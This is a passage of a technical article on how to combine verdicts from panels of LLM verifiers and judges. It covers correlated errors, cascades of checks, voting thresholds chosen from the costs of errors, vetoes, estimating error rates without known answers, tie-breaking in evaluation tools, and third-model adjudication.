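Condorcet's theorem says that a large enough panel of competent members is almost never wrong. Li and Hai derive what replaces this conclusion when errors are correlated. They split each verifier's impression of an item into a part that every panel member shares, $W$, and a part of its own, $\varepsilon_i$:

$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\varepsilon_i.$$

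Here $\rho$ is the latent correlation, and $W$ and all the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent standard normal variables. A larger $Z_i$ means a more misleading impression, and a verifier errs when $Z_i$ exceeds $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. Each verifier is therefore right with probability $p$.

As the panel grows, the individual parts cancel out, because about half of them push each way. The shared part doesn't cancel. The majority is wrong whenever $\sqrt{\rho}\,W$ alone exceeds the threshold, which happens with probability

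$$\varepsilon^\infty = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For verifiers that are right 80% of the time, $\Phi^{-1}(0.8)$ is 0.842. With a latent correlation of 0.6, dividing by $\sqrt{0.6} = 0.775$ gives 1.087, and the probability of exceeding that value is about 14%. An unlimited panel thus removes less than a third of the original 20% error rate. Under the same assumptions three verifiers already bring the error down to about 17%, so the first two additions achieve half of everything that more votes could ever achieve.

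In the running example, three verifiers with a latent correlation of 0.6 would make about 93 errors, compared with 43 if their errors were independent. A panel of unlimited size would still make about 67.

The correlation varies widely between pairs of models. For the middle 90% of the correlations that Li and Hai measured between open-weight models from different families, the error floor at 80% accuracy runs from about 4% to 18%. The formula also assumes that all members are equally accurate and equally correlated with each other, which is not true of any real panel. Li and Hai therefore compared real panels of 3 and 25 judges. Loss, which combines false accepts and false rejects, was lower for the larger panels on three of the four tasks. It fell from 0.245 to 0.194 on fact-checking, for example, but rose from 0.895 to 0.921 on mathematics, where many of the small models were close to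 guessing.

### Later checks face harder errors

Some systems run their checks in series and return an answer only if every check accepts it. If the checks err independently, each one removes the same fraction of the remaining wrong items. Verifiers like A and B pass 20% of wrong items, so the running example's 200 wrong items would fall to 40 after one check, 8 after two and fewer than 2 after three.

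Now suppose that some errors are harder to catch than others. Half of the wrong items contain an error that the verifier misses 35% of the time, and the other half contain one that it misses only 5% of the time. The average miss rate is still 20%, so the first check still leaves 40 wrong items, but 35 of them contain the harder error. The second check passes 31% of the 40, leaving 12.5, and the third passes 34% of those, leaving 4.3.

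Han (2026) develops a general theory of this selection effect in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. Each wrong answer has its own probability $\alpha$ of passing a check. It passes $k$ checks with probability $\alpha^k$, so the share of all wrong answers that pass all $k$ is the average of $\alpha^k$. Independence predicts a different share, the $k$-th power of the average $\alpha$. Unless $\alpha$ is the same for every answer, the actual share shrinks more slowly than this prediction as checks are added, so each successive check adds less evidence than the one before.

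Han works through a case in which half of the answers are wrong and no check rejects a correct one. Each check passes 30% of wrong answers on average, and the correlation between two checks on a wrong answer is 0.3. The table shows the share of returned answers that are wrong.

| Checks | Wrong if errors are independent | Wrong with correlation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 1 |
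| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% | 20 |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | about 3,000 |

A single check performs equally well in both columns, so its measured accuracy can't be used to tell them apart. It is a mistake to assume that each later check will work as well as the first, since the second passes 51% of the wrong answers that reach it and the third passes 62%.

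If some errors pass every time, reliability also has a limit. Suppose the verifier never rejects correct work but can never detect 10 of the 200 wrong items in the running example. However many checks the operator adds, at least 10 of the 810 returned items will be wrong.

Adding more checks can even make the output worse if they sometimes reject correct work. In one of Han's examples, each check accepts on average 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so the first check helps. But hardly any of the correct answers are certain to pass each check, while a larger share of the wrong ones nearly always do. A long series of checks therefore removes correct answers faster than wrong ones, and eventually most of the answers that pass every check are wrong.

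All of these figures follow from assumed values, and Han tests the method for estimating those values only on simulated data. No one has confirmed the 3,000-fold gap on a real system. The selection effect arises whenever some errors are harder to catch than others, but its size has to be measured. An operator can estimate the correlation from as few as two verdicts on each of a set of known errors. Han argues that these should be errors the answering model itself made, because a verifier may easily catch artificial mistakes yet overlook the kind its own model family tends to make. If Han is right, Li and Hai's results on mathematics and code items may be too favourable, because the errors in those items were planted.

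### Whether modelling the shared errors helps

An operator who knows that verifiers share errors might be able to use a rule that corrects for them. A benchmark of legal questions seems to show how much such a rule could improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively have the right answer but that voting cannot recover it.

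The 98.4% is weaker evidence than it looks, because at least one of fifteen people guessing at random among four options would be right on 98.7% of questions. The majority result is more informative. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and a majority vote among independent voters with the same accuracies would have been right roughly 99% of the time. The actual majority beat the average model by ten points but fell well short of 99%.

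When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues read this as a sign of shared misconceptions, but they don't say how much agreement chance alone would produce with only three wrong options. Flawed questions also caused some of the shared errors. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document the models had not received, and one contained an answer option that contradicted itself.

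Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, do compare shared errors with chance. Nine models of at most 3 billion parameters answered 1,560 questions, mostly multiple-choice. When two models from different lineages were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 43.9% of the time, 11.6 percentage points more than expected if their errors were independent. For models from the same lineage, the excess was 10.3 points. As in the two studies of judges, a common origin made little difference.

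The main purpose of the study was to combine the answers without an answer key. The method estimates each model's reliability from the pattern of agreement across many questions, then gives reliable models more weight. It assumes that the models err independently. Even so, it was right on 76.9% of questions, compared with 63.0% for a simple majority and 75.0% for the best model. (The weighted method also used eight sampled answers from each model. With one answer each, it scored 72.3%.)

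Rozza and colleagues then added shared errors to the method by allowing each question to have a "lure", a wrong answer that attracts several models at once. With repeated sampling, accuracy fell to 76.2% when the lure affected models of one lineage and to 76.4% when it affected the whole group. The lure made almost no difference with single answers.

The study found shared errors, and this result shows only that one way of modelling them did not improve the choice of answer. Shared errors could still do harm. The models were also answering questions rather than judging other models' work. Two models that answer wrongly can choose different options, which splits the wrong votes and can let a weighted vote pick the right answer. But two verifiers that wrongly accept an item give the same verdict, and if the whole panel accepts it, no weighting of the votes can reverse the outcome.

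Kohli had much less success with weighting. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised the panel's score on MNLI only from 72.0% to 72.2%, even though Kohli used the answer key to set the weights. This is probably because Kohli's judges all scored between 64% and 72%, which left little to gain from favouring some over others. Rozza's models ranged from 24% to 75% accuracy, so a good deal of the improvement there came from ignoring the weak ones. Kohli also tried weights that took the correlations between judges into account. On RewardBench, these closed about a fifth of the gap between the panel's actual score and the score predicted for independent judges, but on one of the other datasets they did worse than a simple majority vote.

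Li and Hai provide the best evidence in favour of modelling the correlations. They estimated each panel's error rates and correlations on half the items and predicted its losses on the other half. Predictions that assumed independence explained 84.0% of the variation in the actual losses. Including the correlations raised this to 96.7% and cut the typical prediction error by more than half. Using the correlations to choose how many accepts to require had a smaller benefit, lowering the average loss by 3% compared with the best choice under independence. Both halves of the data came from the same four benchmarks, so an operator with different work would need to estimate the correlations again.

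These results conflict less than they seem to. Knowing the correlations helps the operator estimate how often an agreed verdict is wrong, but it doesn't provide any evidence that the verifiers lacked. The method of Rozza and colleagues shows why that estimate matters even when it doesn't change which answer is chosen. The method's average confidence in its chosen answers was 99.1%, but only 76.9% of them were right. Part of the excess came from counting eight samples from one model as separate pieces of evidence, though average confidence was still 91.7% when the researchers counted them as one. An operator who used those probabilities to decide which items needed no further checking would let through many wrong answers, even though modelling the shared errors might not have changed the answers chosen.

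## Majority, unanimity and veto: choosing a voting rule by the cost of errors

The operator needs a rule that turns the verifiers' verdicts into one decision. In the simplest rules, a panel of $n$ verifiers accepts an item if at least $k$ of them accept it. For unanimity $k = n$, for a majority vote $k$ is just above half of $n$, and if one accept is enough $k = 1$. A veto is the same kind of rule, stated in terms of rejects. If any 4 rejects out of 14 verdicts block an item, the item needs at least 11 accepts.

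Raising $k$ reduces false accepts and increases false rejects. Suppose a third verifier with the same error rates joins A and B in the running example, and all three err independently. The expected counts for the thousand items are:

| Accepts | Correct work | Wrong work | Odds that the work is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 583.2 | 1.6 | 364.5 |
| 2 | 194.4 | 19.2 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 21.6 | 76.8 | 0.28 |
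| 0 | 0.8 | 102.4 | 0.008 |

If one accept is enough, the panel passes about 98 of the 200 wrong items and rejects fewer than one correct item. A majority vote passes 21 wrong items and rejects 22 correct ones. Unanimity passes fewer than 2 wrong items but rejects 217 correct ones. Majority voting makes the fewest total errors, but the total is the right measure only when a false accept and a false reject are equally harmful.

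### The cost-based decision rule

Let $P$ be the probability that an item is correct, given the verdicts. Accepting it has an expected cost of $(1-P)$ times the cost of a false accept, and rejecting it has an expected cost of $P$ times the cost of a false reject. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

$$\frac{P}{1-P} > \frac{\text{cost of a false accept}}{\text{cost of a false reject}}.$$

The operator should accept the work whenever the odds that it is correct exceed the cost ratio.

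In the three-verifier example, requiring only one accept is best if the cost ratio is between 0.008 and 0.28, a majority if it is between 0.28 and 10.1, and unanimity if it is between 10.1 and 364.5. For instance, if a false accept costs 20 times as much as a false reject, the errors under a majority vote cost as much as 438 false rejects, compared with 249 under unanimity. The operator rarely knows the ratio exactly, but the ranges are wide, so a rough estimate is often good enough.

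The operator can use the same rule to settle a split between A and B without a third verdict. After a split, the odds that an item is correct are 2.25 to 1. If a false accept is less than 2.25 times as bad as a false reject, the operator should accept all 208 split items, and otherwise reject them all. More evidence might still be worth gathering, but the operator can make a defensible decision without it.

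### When a majority vote is the best rule

Suppose every verifier has the same error rates and they err independently. Write $a$ for the likelihood ratio of an accept and $b$ for that of a reject. With $j$ accepts out of $n$, the odds are

$$\text{prior odds} \times a^{\,j} \times b^{\,n-j}.$$

If the verifiers are equally good at recognising correct and wrong work, one accept cancels one reject. If the prior odds also equal the cost ratio, the odds after the vote exceed it exactly when accepts outnumber rejects, so a majority vote is optimal for a panel of any odd size. A majority may still be the best threshold outside these conditions. In the example, it stays best over a wide range because changing one verdict from reject to accept multiplies the odds by 36.

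The best voting rule also depends on how much of the batch is correct. If wrongly accepting work and wrongly rejecting it are equally harmful, a majority of three such verifiers is the best rule as long as between 28% and 93% of the work is correct. If only 20% is correct, work that gets two accepts and one reject has odds of 0.63 to 1 of being correct. It is more likely to be wrong, so the panel should require unanimity to accept it.

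Lenient verifiers raise the share of accept votes needed to favour a piece of work. Consider judges that accept 96% of correct work and 75% of wrong work. An accept multiplies the odds that the work is correct by only 1.28, while a reject divides them by 6.25, so it takes more than seven accepts to offset one reject. In a very large panel of such judges, about 88% would have to accept before the votes favoured the work being correct.

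Correlated errors weaken the strictest and the most permissive rules. If A and B err independently, they both accept 8 of the 200 wrong items. With the correlation of 0.391 that Kohli measured, they both accept about 21, so unanimity offers much less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

Li and Hai also show that a simple threshold can be the wrong kind of rule when verifiers share more errors on wrong work than on correct work. For example, if nine verifiers like A and B err independently on correct work, but 10 wrong items fool all of them, then about 310 correct items get nine accepts and another 310 get eight. Those 10 wrong items also get nine accepts, while almost no wrong item gets eight. An item with one dissent is therefore more likely to be correct than an item with none, and with a cost ratio above 31 the operator should accept items with eight accepts and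 reject those with nine. An operator would need a large labelled sample to detect such a pattern.

In their test on the second half of their items, Li and Hai also measured how much the choice of threshold matters. They defined the loss as the false-reject rate plus a multiple of the false-accept rate, using multiples of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Each multiple is the cost ratio divided by the prior odds. The prior odds are 4 in the running example, so these multiples correspond to cost ratios from 1 to 16.

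| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss × 100 |
|---|---|
| Majority | 60.25 |
| From costs and error rates, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| From costs, error rates and correlations | 50.77 |

For comparison, an operator who ignored the verdicts and accepted or rejected everything, whichever cost less, would average 75 if the five multiples count equally.

Replacing the majority vote with a cost-based threshold achieved 82% of the total improvement. Modelling correlations added 1.73 points, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 2.33. The two methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases, so different thresholds must often have led to similar losses. The cost-based calculation also adjusted for how lenient or strict each model was, so the larger gain can't be attributed to costs alone. In practice, costs and error rates should be estimated before building an elaborate model of the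 correlations.

### Minority veto against lenient judges

Some real judges are as lenient as those in the calculation above. In *Beyond Consensus*, a study led from the National University of Singapore, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

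Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted the least valid feedback, 83.8%. Condorcet's theorem implies that a majority vote of such lenient judges can catch less wrong work than the judges do individually. A majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

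Jain and colleagues used the verdicts to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The table shows by how many percentage points the estimates differed from the experts' figures. The first four rows give the largest error across the six labelled models.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, original data | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairs to missing verdicts | 4.8 |
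| Veto by any 4 of the 14, after repairs | 2.8 |
| Calibration with five labelled sets | 1.2 |

Missing verdicts caused much of the majority vote's error. The judges failed to return a usable verdict 9.7% of the time, often because they misquoted the feedback or its line number. The majority rule required 8 accepts, so each missing verdict effectively counted as a reject. The veto required 4 actual rejects, so missing verdicts could not trigger it, and repairing the data made little difference to its results. The repairs reduced missing verdicts to 3.5%, so the fairest comparison is between the figures after repair, 4.8 and 2.8.

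Letting a few judges veto makes sense because the judges are lenient. If 14 judges accepted 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback, and erred independently, three rejections would be enough to make a piece of feedback more likely invalid than valid. The threshold of four is close to this, but Jain and colleagues needed labelled data to find it, and the best threshold would differ for other judges or other work.

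The veto's small error is also little evidence that its individual decisions are right. It accepted 95.5% of valid feedback and caught 30.9% of invalid feedback. Out of 1,000 pieces, 925 of them valid, it would wrongly reject about 42 and wrongly accept about 52. These errors nearly cancel, so the estimated share of valid feedback is 93.5%, close to the true 92.5%. But 94 individual decisions are wrong, compared with 75 if the operator accepted everything. For single items, this veto is better than accepting everything only if a false accept does at least 1.8 times as much harm as a false reject. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, and no threshold can catch that without rejecting everything.

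The calibration method works backwards from a judge's known error rates. If a judge accepts a share $s$ of correct work and a share $f$ of wrong work, and a share $g$ of the batch is correct, the judge will accept a share

$$A = g\,s + (1-g)\,f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \frac{A-f}{s-f}.$$

Verifier A in the running example accepts 76% of the batch. Correcting for its error rates gives $(0.76-0.20)/(0.90-0.20) = 0.80$, the true share of correct work. Jain and colleagues fitted this equation to all 14 judges at once, using the labelled sets to fix the error rates.

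With no labels, the method was wrong by up to 15.8 points. One labelled set brought its error level with the best veto's 2.8 points, and five reduced it to 1.2. Part of the drop to 1.2 may come from how the errors were summarised. The veto's 2.8 is its worst result among six models. Calibrating on five of the six sets leaves only one model to test, and the 1.2 is an average over the six ways of choosing that model.

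Calibration assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same from one model's work to another's. It also magnifies errors when judges are lenient. If $s$ is 0.96 and $f$ is 0.75, an error of one percentage point in the acceptance rate moves the estimate by almost five. The team spent about 200 hours labelling the five sets it added to an existing one. Calibration also gives only a corrected share for the whole batch and doesn't identify the wrong items.

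### Weighted votes

Counting accept votes gives every verifier equal weight. When error rates differ, the operator can instead weight each verdict by the evidence it provides. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that when checks err independently given the truth, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logs of those ratios add. The operator starts with the log prior odds, adds the log likelihood ratio for each verdict, and accepts if the total exceeds the log of the cost ratio.

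If a verifier is right with the same probability $p$ on correct and wrong work, its vote to accept adds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ to the total, and its vote to reject subtracts the same amount. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this weighting in 1982, in work on how people of unequal skill should decide together between two options.

Suppose one verifier is right 95% of the time and two others are right 80% of the time, with equal costs and half of the work correct. The weights are 2.94 for the strong verifier and 1.39 for each of the others. The strong verifier outweighs the other two together, so the best decision is always to follow it. A simple majority of the three is right 94.4% of the time, slightly less than the strong verifier alone. Three weaker verifiers would have a combined weight of 4.16, enough to overrule the strong one if they all disagreed with it.

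A lenient or strict verifier needs separate weights for its accepts and its rejects. For the judge that accepts 96% of correct work and 75% of wrong work, an accept adds 0.25 and a reject subtracts 1.83. A verifier that accepts wrong work more often than correct work is also useful if the operator has measured this, because the operator can then count its accepts against the item.

Log-odds weights fail when the verifiers' errors are correlated. If a model always repeats itself, counting three calls to it as separate votes gives it three times its proper weight. The weights also fail when the error rates are estimated from too few examples. A verifier that accepts none of 20 wrong test items appears to have a false-accept rate of zero, which would give its accepts infinite weight and let it overrule any panel. A true rate as high as 14% would produce that result one time in twenty.

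### Estimating error rates without known answers

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each verifier's error rates from the verdicts alone. The Dawid-Skene method starts with a guess about each item, such as the share of verifiers that accepted it, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Treat the current guesses as the truth, weighted by their probabilities, and calculate how often each verifier accepts correct and wrong work, as well as the share of the batch that is correct.
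2. Use those rates in Bayes' rule to calculate a new probability that each item is correct.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. A verifier's influence rises or falls depending on how often it agrees with otherwise reliable verifiers.

The verdicts of two verifiers alone can't show whether the operator should accept or reject the items they split on. In the running example, the operator sees 656 double accepts, 136 double rejects and 208 splits, with each verifier the lone accepter in half of the splits. These totals fit a batch with 800 correct items and verifiers that accept 90% of correct work and 20% of wrong work. They fit equally well, to the nearest item, if only 700 items are correct and the verifiers accept 94.3% of correct work and 33.2% of wrong work. The share of split items that are correct is 69% in the first case and 36% in the second. If the two kinds of error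 are equally bad, the operator should therefore accept the splits in the first case and reject them in the second.

Three verifiers give as many observable frequencies as unknown rates, so the method can usually solve for the rates if the verifiers err independently. It must also assume that most of the verifiers are better than chance, because swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" throughout would fit the data just as well.

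Shared errors are the more serious problem. If most of the panel makes the same mistake, the method treats the mistake as correct, raises its estimate of those verifiers' accuracy and lowers its estimate of the dissenter's. In the Office benchmark, where GPT-5.4's verdict almost always matched the majority of three, the method would probably rate GPT-5.4 as nearly perfect only because it was stricter than one of the other verifiers and more lenient than the other. In the Thai bar examination, it would tend to treat the strict examiner's reading of the rules as an error.

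The method can improve a panel whose members differ greatly in ability, as the similar method of Rozza and colleagues did, but the confidence it assigns to its answers can be far too high. Estimates made without labels are therefore more useful for deciding which verifiers to trust than for deciding when it is safe to rely on the panel.

### Ties, abstentions and failed calls

A rule that requires at least $k$ accepts never produces a tie between two labels, because the count either reaches $k$ or falls short. Ties arise when the operator asks for a majority without specifying what happens at exactly half. If four verifiers like A and B split two against two, the odds are 1.27, so the cost-based rule accepts the item if the cost ratio is below 1.27 and rejects it if the ratio is higher.

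With three or more labels, even an odd-sized panel can tie. If five judges return two accepts, two partial passes and one reject, no label has a majority and the top two are tied. Four judges gave at least partial credit, but three withheld a full pass, so the outcome depends on whether the operator meant to ask about partial credit or a full pass. When the labels have an order, the operator can take the median vote, here a partial pass. Unordered labels, such as the categories of coding failure in Hamdi and colleagues' study, have no median.

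An abstention may be evidence. If a verifier answers "cannot tell" on 5% of correct items and 15% of wrong ones, an abstention divides the odds that the item is correct by 3. A call that fails because of, say, a network fault carries no information, and the operator should calculate the odds from the remaining verdicts. If the third verifier's call fails and A and B split, the odds are 2.25. Requiring two accepts out of the original three would treat the failed call as a reject, as if the odds were 0.28.

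The default voting rule in evaluation software can decide items without the operator noticing. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lets several models grade the same answer. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, the reference page for its grading functions, a grade now needs more than half of the panel, and otherwise the answer stays unscored. Under the previous default, the most common grade won and the order of the model list broke ties. With two graders, the result was therefore always the grade from the model listed first.

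In MLflow, an open-source platform for developing and testing AI applications, the majority-voting function breaks ties by choosing the label that comes first alphabetically. The result therefore depends on how the operator named the labels: a tie between "True" and "False" or "yes" and "no" is a fail, but a tie between "accept" and "reject" or "correct" and "incorrect" is a pass. If any judge returns no verdict, the function stops with an error.

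The judge panel in Microsoft's evaluation tool Vally averages the scores by default, but the operator can choose a majority vote instead. According to Microsoft's *Grader* documentation, a tied vote falls back to the average score, which by default passes if it is at least 0.5. With pass-or-fail scores, an even split averages 0.5 and so passes. The tool also drops judges whose calls fail, which can reduce a panel of three to two.

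| Tool and rule | Two judges split | One of three calls fails and the other two split |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect, current default | Unscored | Unscored |
| Inspect, previous default | First model on the list decides | First remaining model on the list decides |
| MLflow, majority vote | Alphabetically first label wins | Error |
| Microsoft, majority vote | Average score decides | Average of the two remaining scores decides |

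If one judge answers "True" and another "False", the item can therefore be left unscored, failed or passed, depending on the software. Leaving it unscored at least shows that the disagreement is unresolved, but UK AISI's *Model Grading* guide notes that Inspect's metrics exclude unscored items, so the operator has to check how many there are. Operators can also easily adopt the older rule by accident, because an example in UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* guide still combines graders by the most common grade and describes this as roughly how the built-in graders work.

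An operator can set $k$ directly instead of relying on these defaults. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* guide lists an option that passes an item if at least $k$ scores are correct. Inspect can also run graders one after another and stop at the first full pass, which saves money but amounts to an any-one-accepts rule. The *Multiple Scorers* guide warns against placing graders prone to false accepts early in such a sequence. With three verifiers like A and B in sequence, about 98 of the 200 wrong items would pass, compared with 40 for one verifier.

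### Voting on criteria or on the verdict

A panel can also produce two different majorities from the same judgments. Suppose a citation passes only if the source is relevant to the claim and also supports it, as in Leung and colleagues' study, and three verifiers judge both criteria:

| | Relevant | Supports the claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier 1 | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| Verifier 2 | Yes | No | Reject |
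| Verifier 3 | No | Yes | Reject |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Reject |

If the operator counts votes on each criterion, the citation meets both by two votes to one and passes. If the operator counts final verdicts, it fails by two votes to one. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, because a panel of judges can face the same conflict when a verdict depends on several findings.

With three verifiers and two criteria, the methods disagree only on this pattern, regardless of which verifier holds which view. Voting on the criteria passes everything that voting on the verdict passes, plus these cases, so it is the more lenient rule. The cost ratio can therefore settle the choice.

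Suppose each verifier is right 80% of the time on each criterion, all their errors are independent, and each criterion has an even chance of being met regardless of the other. A criterion with two yes votes and one no vote then has an 80% chance of being met. If both criteria get that vote, the chance that both are met is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, or odds of 1.78 to 1, so the operator should pass the citation only if the cost ratio is below 1.78. If the verifiers are right only 70% of the time, that chance falls to 49%, and with equal costs the citation should narrowly fail even though a majority voted yes on each criterion.

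Majority votes on separate criteria give less assurance that the work meets all of them as the number of criteria grows. If five independent criteria each have an 80% chance of being met, the chance that all five are met is only 33%. When the work has to meet every criterion, an operator who has verifiers vote on each one should therefore require more than a bare majority on each.

Recording the votes on each criterion is still worthwhile, whichever rule the operator uses. In the table, Verifiers 2 and 3 both reject, but they contradict each other on relevance and support. Counting only their verdicts would hide the two questions that someone needs to check. Final verdicts have an advantage only when they reflect something the listed criteria leave out, such as the retraction of a source that is relevant and supports the claim. In that case the operator should add the missing criterion.

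## Why one extra call with final authority is not a principled tie-break

When two verifiers disagree, the simplest response is to call a third and adopt its verdict. If there are only two possible labels, this always ends the dispute, because the third verdict must match one of the first two. It also adds few calls. In the running example, the operator makes 208 more on top of the original 2,000. The method follows a familiar routine in human annotation, where an expert settles the items on which two annotators disagree.

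Under good conditions the third call is also accurate. If the new verifier has the same error rates as A and B and errs independently of both, it is right on 181 of the 208 splits, which leaves about 43 errors in the batch. The operator already has both verdicts and could accept every split without another call, which would leave 80 errors, so the third call removes 37. Comparing 43 with the 120 errors that either verifier makes alone would overstate the benefit of the third call.

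That saving depends on five assumptions: that the third verifier errs independently of the others, that it is as accurate on disputed cases as on other cases, that one more call is the right number, that agreed verdicts need no further check, and that nobody selects the call based on its answer. An operator who adopts the third verdict assumes all five, and the outcome looks equally final whether or not they hold.

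### The main experiment

*DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) tested the practice on 7,500 answers to factual questions. Five models each answered 300 questions from each of five datasets. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B judged every answer true or false, and when they disagreed, GPT-3.5-turbo gave a third verdict. The first two judges disagreed on 4.7% to 44.3% of answers, depending on the dataset and the answering model. GPT-3.5-turbo settled 1,318 disagreements at an estimated cost of 59 cents. Compared with running all three judges on every answer, this saved 82% of the calls to GPT-3.5-turbo and about 27% of calls overall.

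The combined verdicts agreed more closely with the majority verdict of three human annotators than any single judge did. For Llama's answers to the Natural Questions dataset, Cohen's kappa was 0.927 for the combination, 0.833 for the Llama judge, 0.793 for GPT-3.5 and 0.738 for Mistral.

Badshah and Sajjad also report large gains from "before" to "after" the third verdict, such as a rise in kappa from 0.467 to 0.773 on one set of answers. It is unclear what "before" means, because when two judges disagree there is no final verdict to score until the tie is broken. For Llama's answers to another dataset, AmbigQA, the "before" kappa is 0.881, which matches neither the Llama judge's 0.888 nor the Mistral judge's 0.858. It is therefore safer to compare the "after" kappa with those of the individual judges.

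The published scores also make it possible to work out how GPT-3.5 did on the splits themselves. For 16 of the 25 combinations of answering model and dataset, the kappas, acceptance rates and disagreement counts together fix the number of errors each judge made:

| Verdicts | Errors | Answers judged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 384 | 4,800 | 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 339 | 4,800 | 7.1% |
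| Llama 3.1 70B | 255 | 4,800 | 5.3% |
| Third verdict on splits | 129 | 4,800 | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, splits only | 103 | 587 | 17.5% |

GPT-3.5 was right on about 82% of the splits. Accepting every split would have been right on somewhere between 61% and 70%, so the third call was worth making even though GPT-3.5 was a less accurate judge than Llama.

The conditions were unusually favourable, though. Llama and Mistral were both wrong on only 26 of the 4,800 answers, close to the 23 or so expected if their errors were unrelated, whereas Kohli and Li and Hai measured strongly correlated errors. The likely reason is that Badshah and Sajjad gave every judge the reference answer. A judge comparing an answer with a reference may misread one or the other, but it is less likely to rely on a misconception that other models share. Without the references, performance fell sharply. GPT-3.5's F1,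 an accuracy score from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.966 to 0.470 on one set of answers.

The judges are also several generations old. Newer models probably make fewer slips of this kind, but the experiment can't show whether their remaining slips are as unrelated as those of the older judges.

### A majority vote under another name

With two verifiers and two labels, a third verdict on the splits gives exactly the same result as a majority vote of all three. If A and B agree, they already form a majority and the third vote can't change it. If they split, the third vote decides. The operator is running a three-member panel and skipping the calls that cannot matter. (This assumes that the third verifier judges the item as it would have done on the panel, without seeing the earlier verdicts.)

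The later version of the paper, *CLEV* (Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad, 2025), gives the same approach a more accurate name, "Lightweight Efficient Voting".

DAFE and a majority vote of the same three judges should therefore have identical scores. Badshah and Sajjad found that most of the scores match closely, but on Mixtral's answers to TriviaQA, the majority vote has a kappa of 0.90 and DAFE has 0.76. They attribute such gaps to rare cases in which all three judges err, but a majority vote of the same verdicts would get those cases wrong too. Either some verdicts or the scoring changed between the two runs. The 82% above is therefore approximate, and the majority-vote scores would put it nearer 86%.

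Giving a third verifier "final authority" when the first two disagree adds nothing to a majority vote of three, because the two rules are equivalent. The third verifier still has one vote, which decides the result because the other two are split. The practice therefore has the same limits as a majority of three, which is the best rule only for some cost ratios.

With more than two labels, giving the third verifier final authority is not always equivalent to majority voting. If verifier A accepts, B gives a partial pass and the third rejects, there is no majority, yet the third verifier's decision stands even though neither of the others supported it.

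### Overruling two verifiers at once

Final authority matters when the panel has three members, because one more verdict can then overturn a majority. In the coding study by Hamdi and colleagues, the adjudicator, GPT-6 Astra, had this power over a panel of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Astra was not told which model had given which labels. It could remove labels the panel had assigned and add labels no panel member had proposed.

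Astra used its authority to overrule the majority. Hamdi and colleagues report how often the judges assigned each label and how well they agreed, and these figures limit what a vote could have produced:

- For tests that shared an error with the code, at most 69 cases could have had a majority in favour of the label. The final count is 71, so Astra assigned it against the majority at least twice.
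- For code that an agent changed after its last test, at most 14 cases could have had the label from any judge. The final count is 15, so Astra added it at least once when all three judges had left it out.

All six categories of failure were more common in the final labels than in the average judge's labels. It is unknown whether Astra's changes were improvements, because Hamdi and colleagues did not compare the final labels with human ones. They acknowledge that both the judges and the adjudicator may have misclassified cases.

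If the verifiers err independently and one accept cancels one reject, a two-to-one majority carries only as much evidence as a single verdict. An adjudicator should therefore overrule the majority if it is more accurate than one panel member, but not if it is only as accurate. In the running example, an item with two accepts and one reject has odds of 10.1 to 1 of being correct. If a fourth verifier with the same error rates rejects it, the odds fall to 1.27 to 1. The item is still more likely correct than wrong, but an operator who gives the fourth verifier final authority would reject it.

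The majority's extra vote can also disappear before the adjudicator sees the case. UNU's *Adjudication Logic*, which describes a paper-review tool from the United Nations University, gives an example in which two AI reviews recommend "revise and resubmit", with scores of 64 and 62, and one recommends rejection, with a score of 40.4. The tool picks the highest-scoring review on each side and asks a judge model to compare the two, so the outcome no longer depends on whether the panel split two to one or one to one. In the running example, ignoring the second accept would understate the odds by a factor of 4.5. (The two favourable reviews in UNU's example both used the same DeepSeek model, so the extra vote may deserve less than full weight, but it still deserves some.)

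The selection method could also bias the comparison. If the scores rate the paper, as UNU's examples suggest, picking the highest-scoring review on each side means the judge would compare the most favorable review with the mildest rejection.

### An independent third verdict

The value of a third call depends heavily on its independence from the first two. In the running example, if the third call goes to the same model as A, and that model always gives the same verdict on the same item, the third verdict matches A's on every split. The final result is then always A's verdict, and B's thousand calls have no effect on it.

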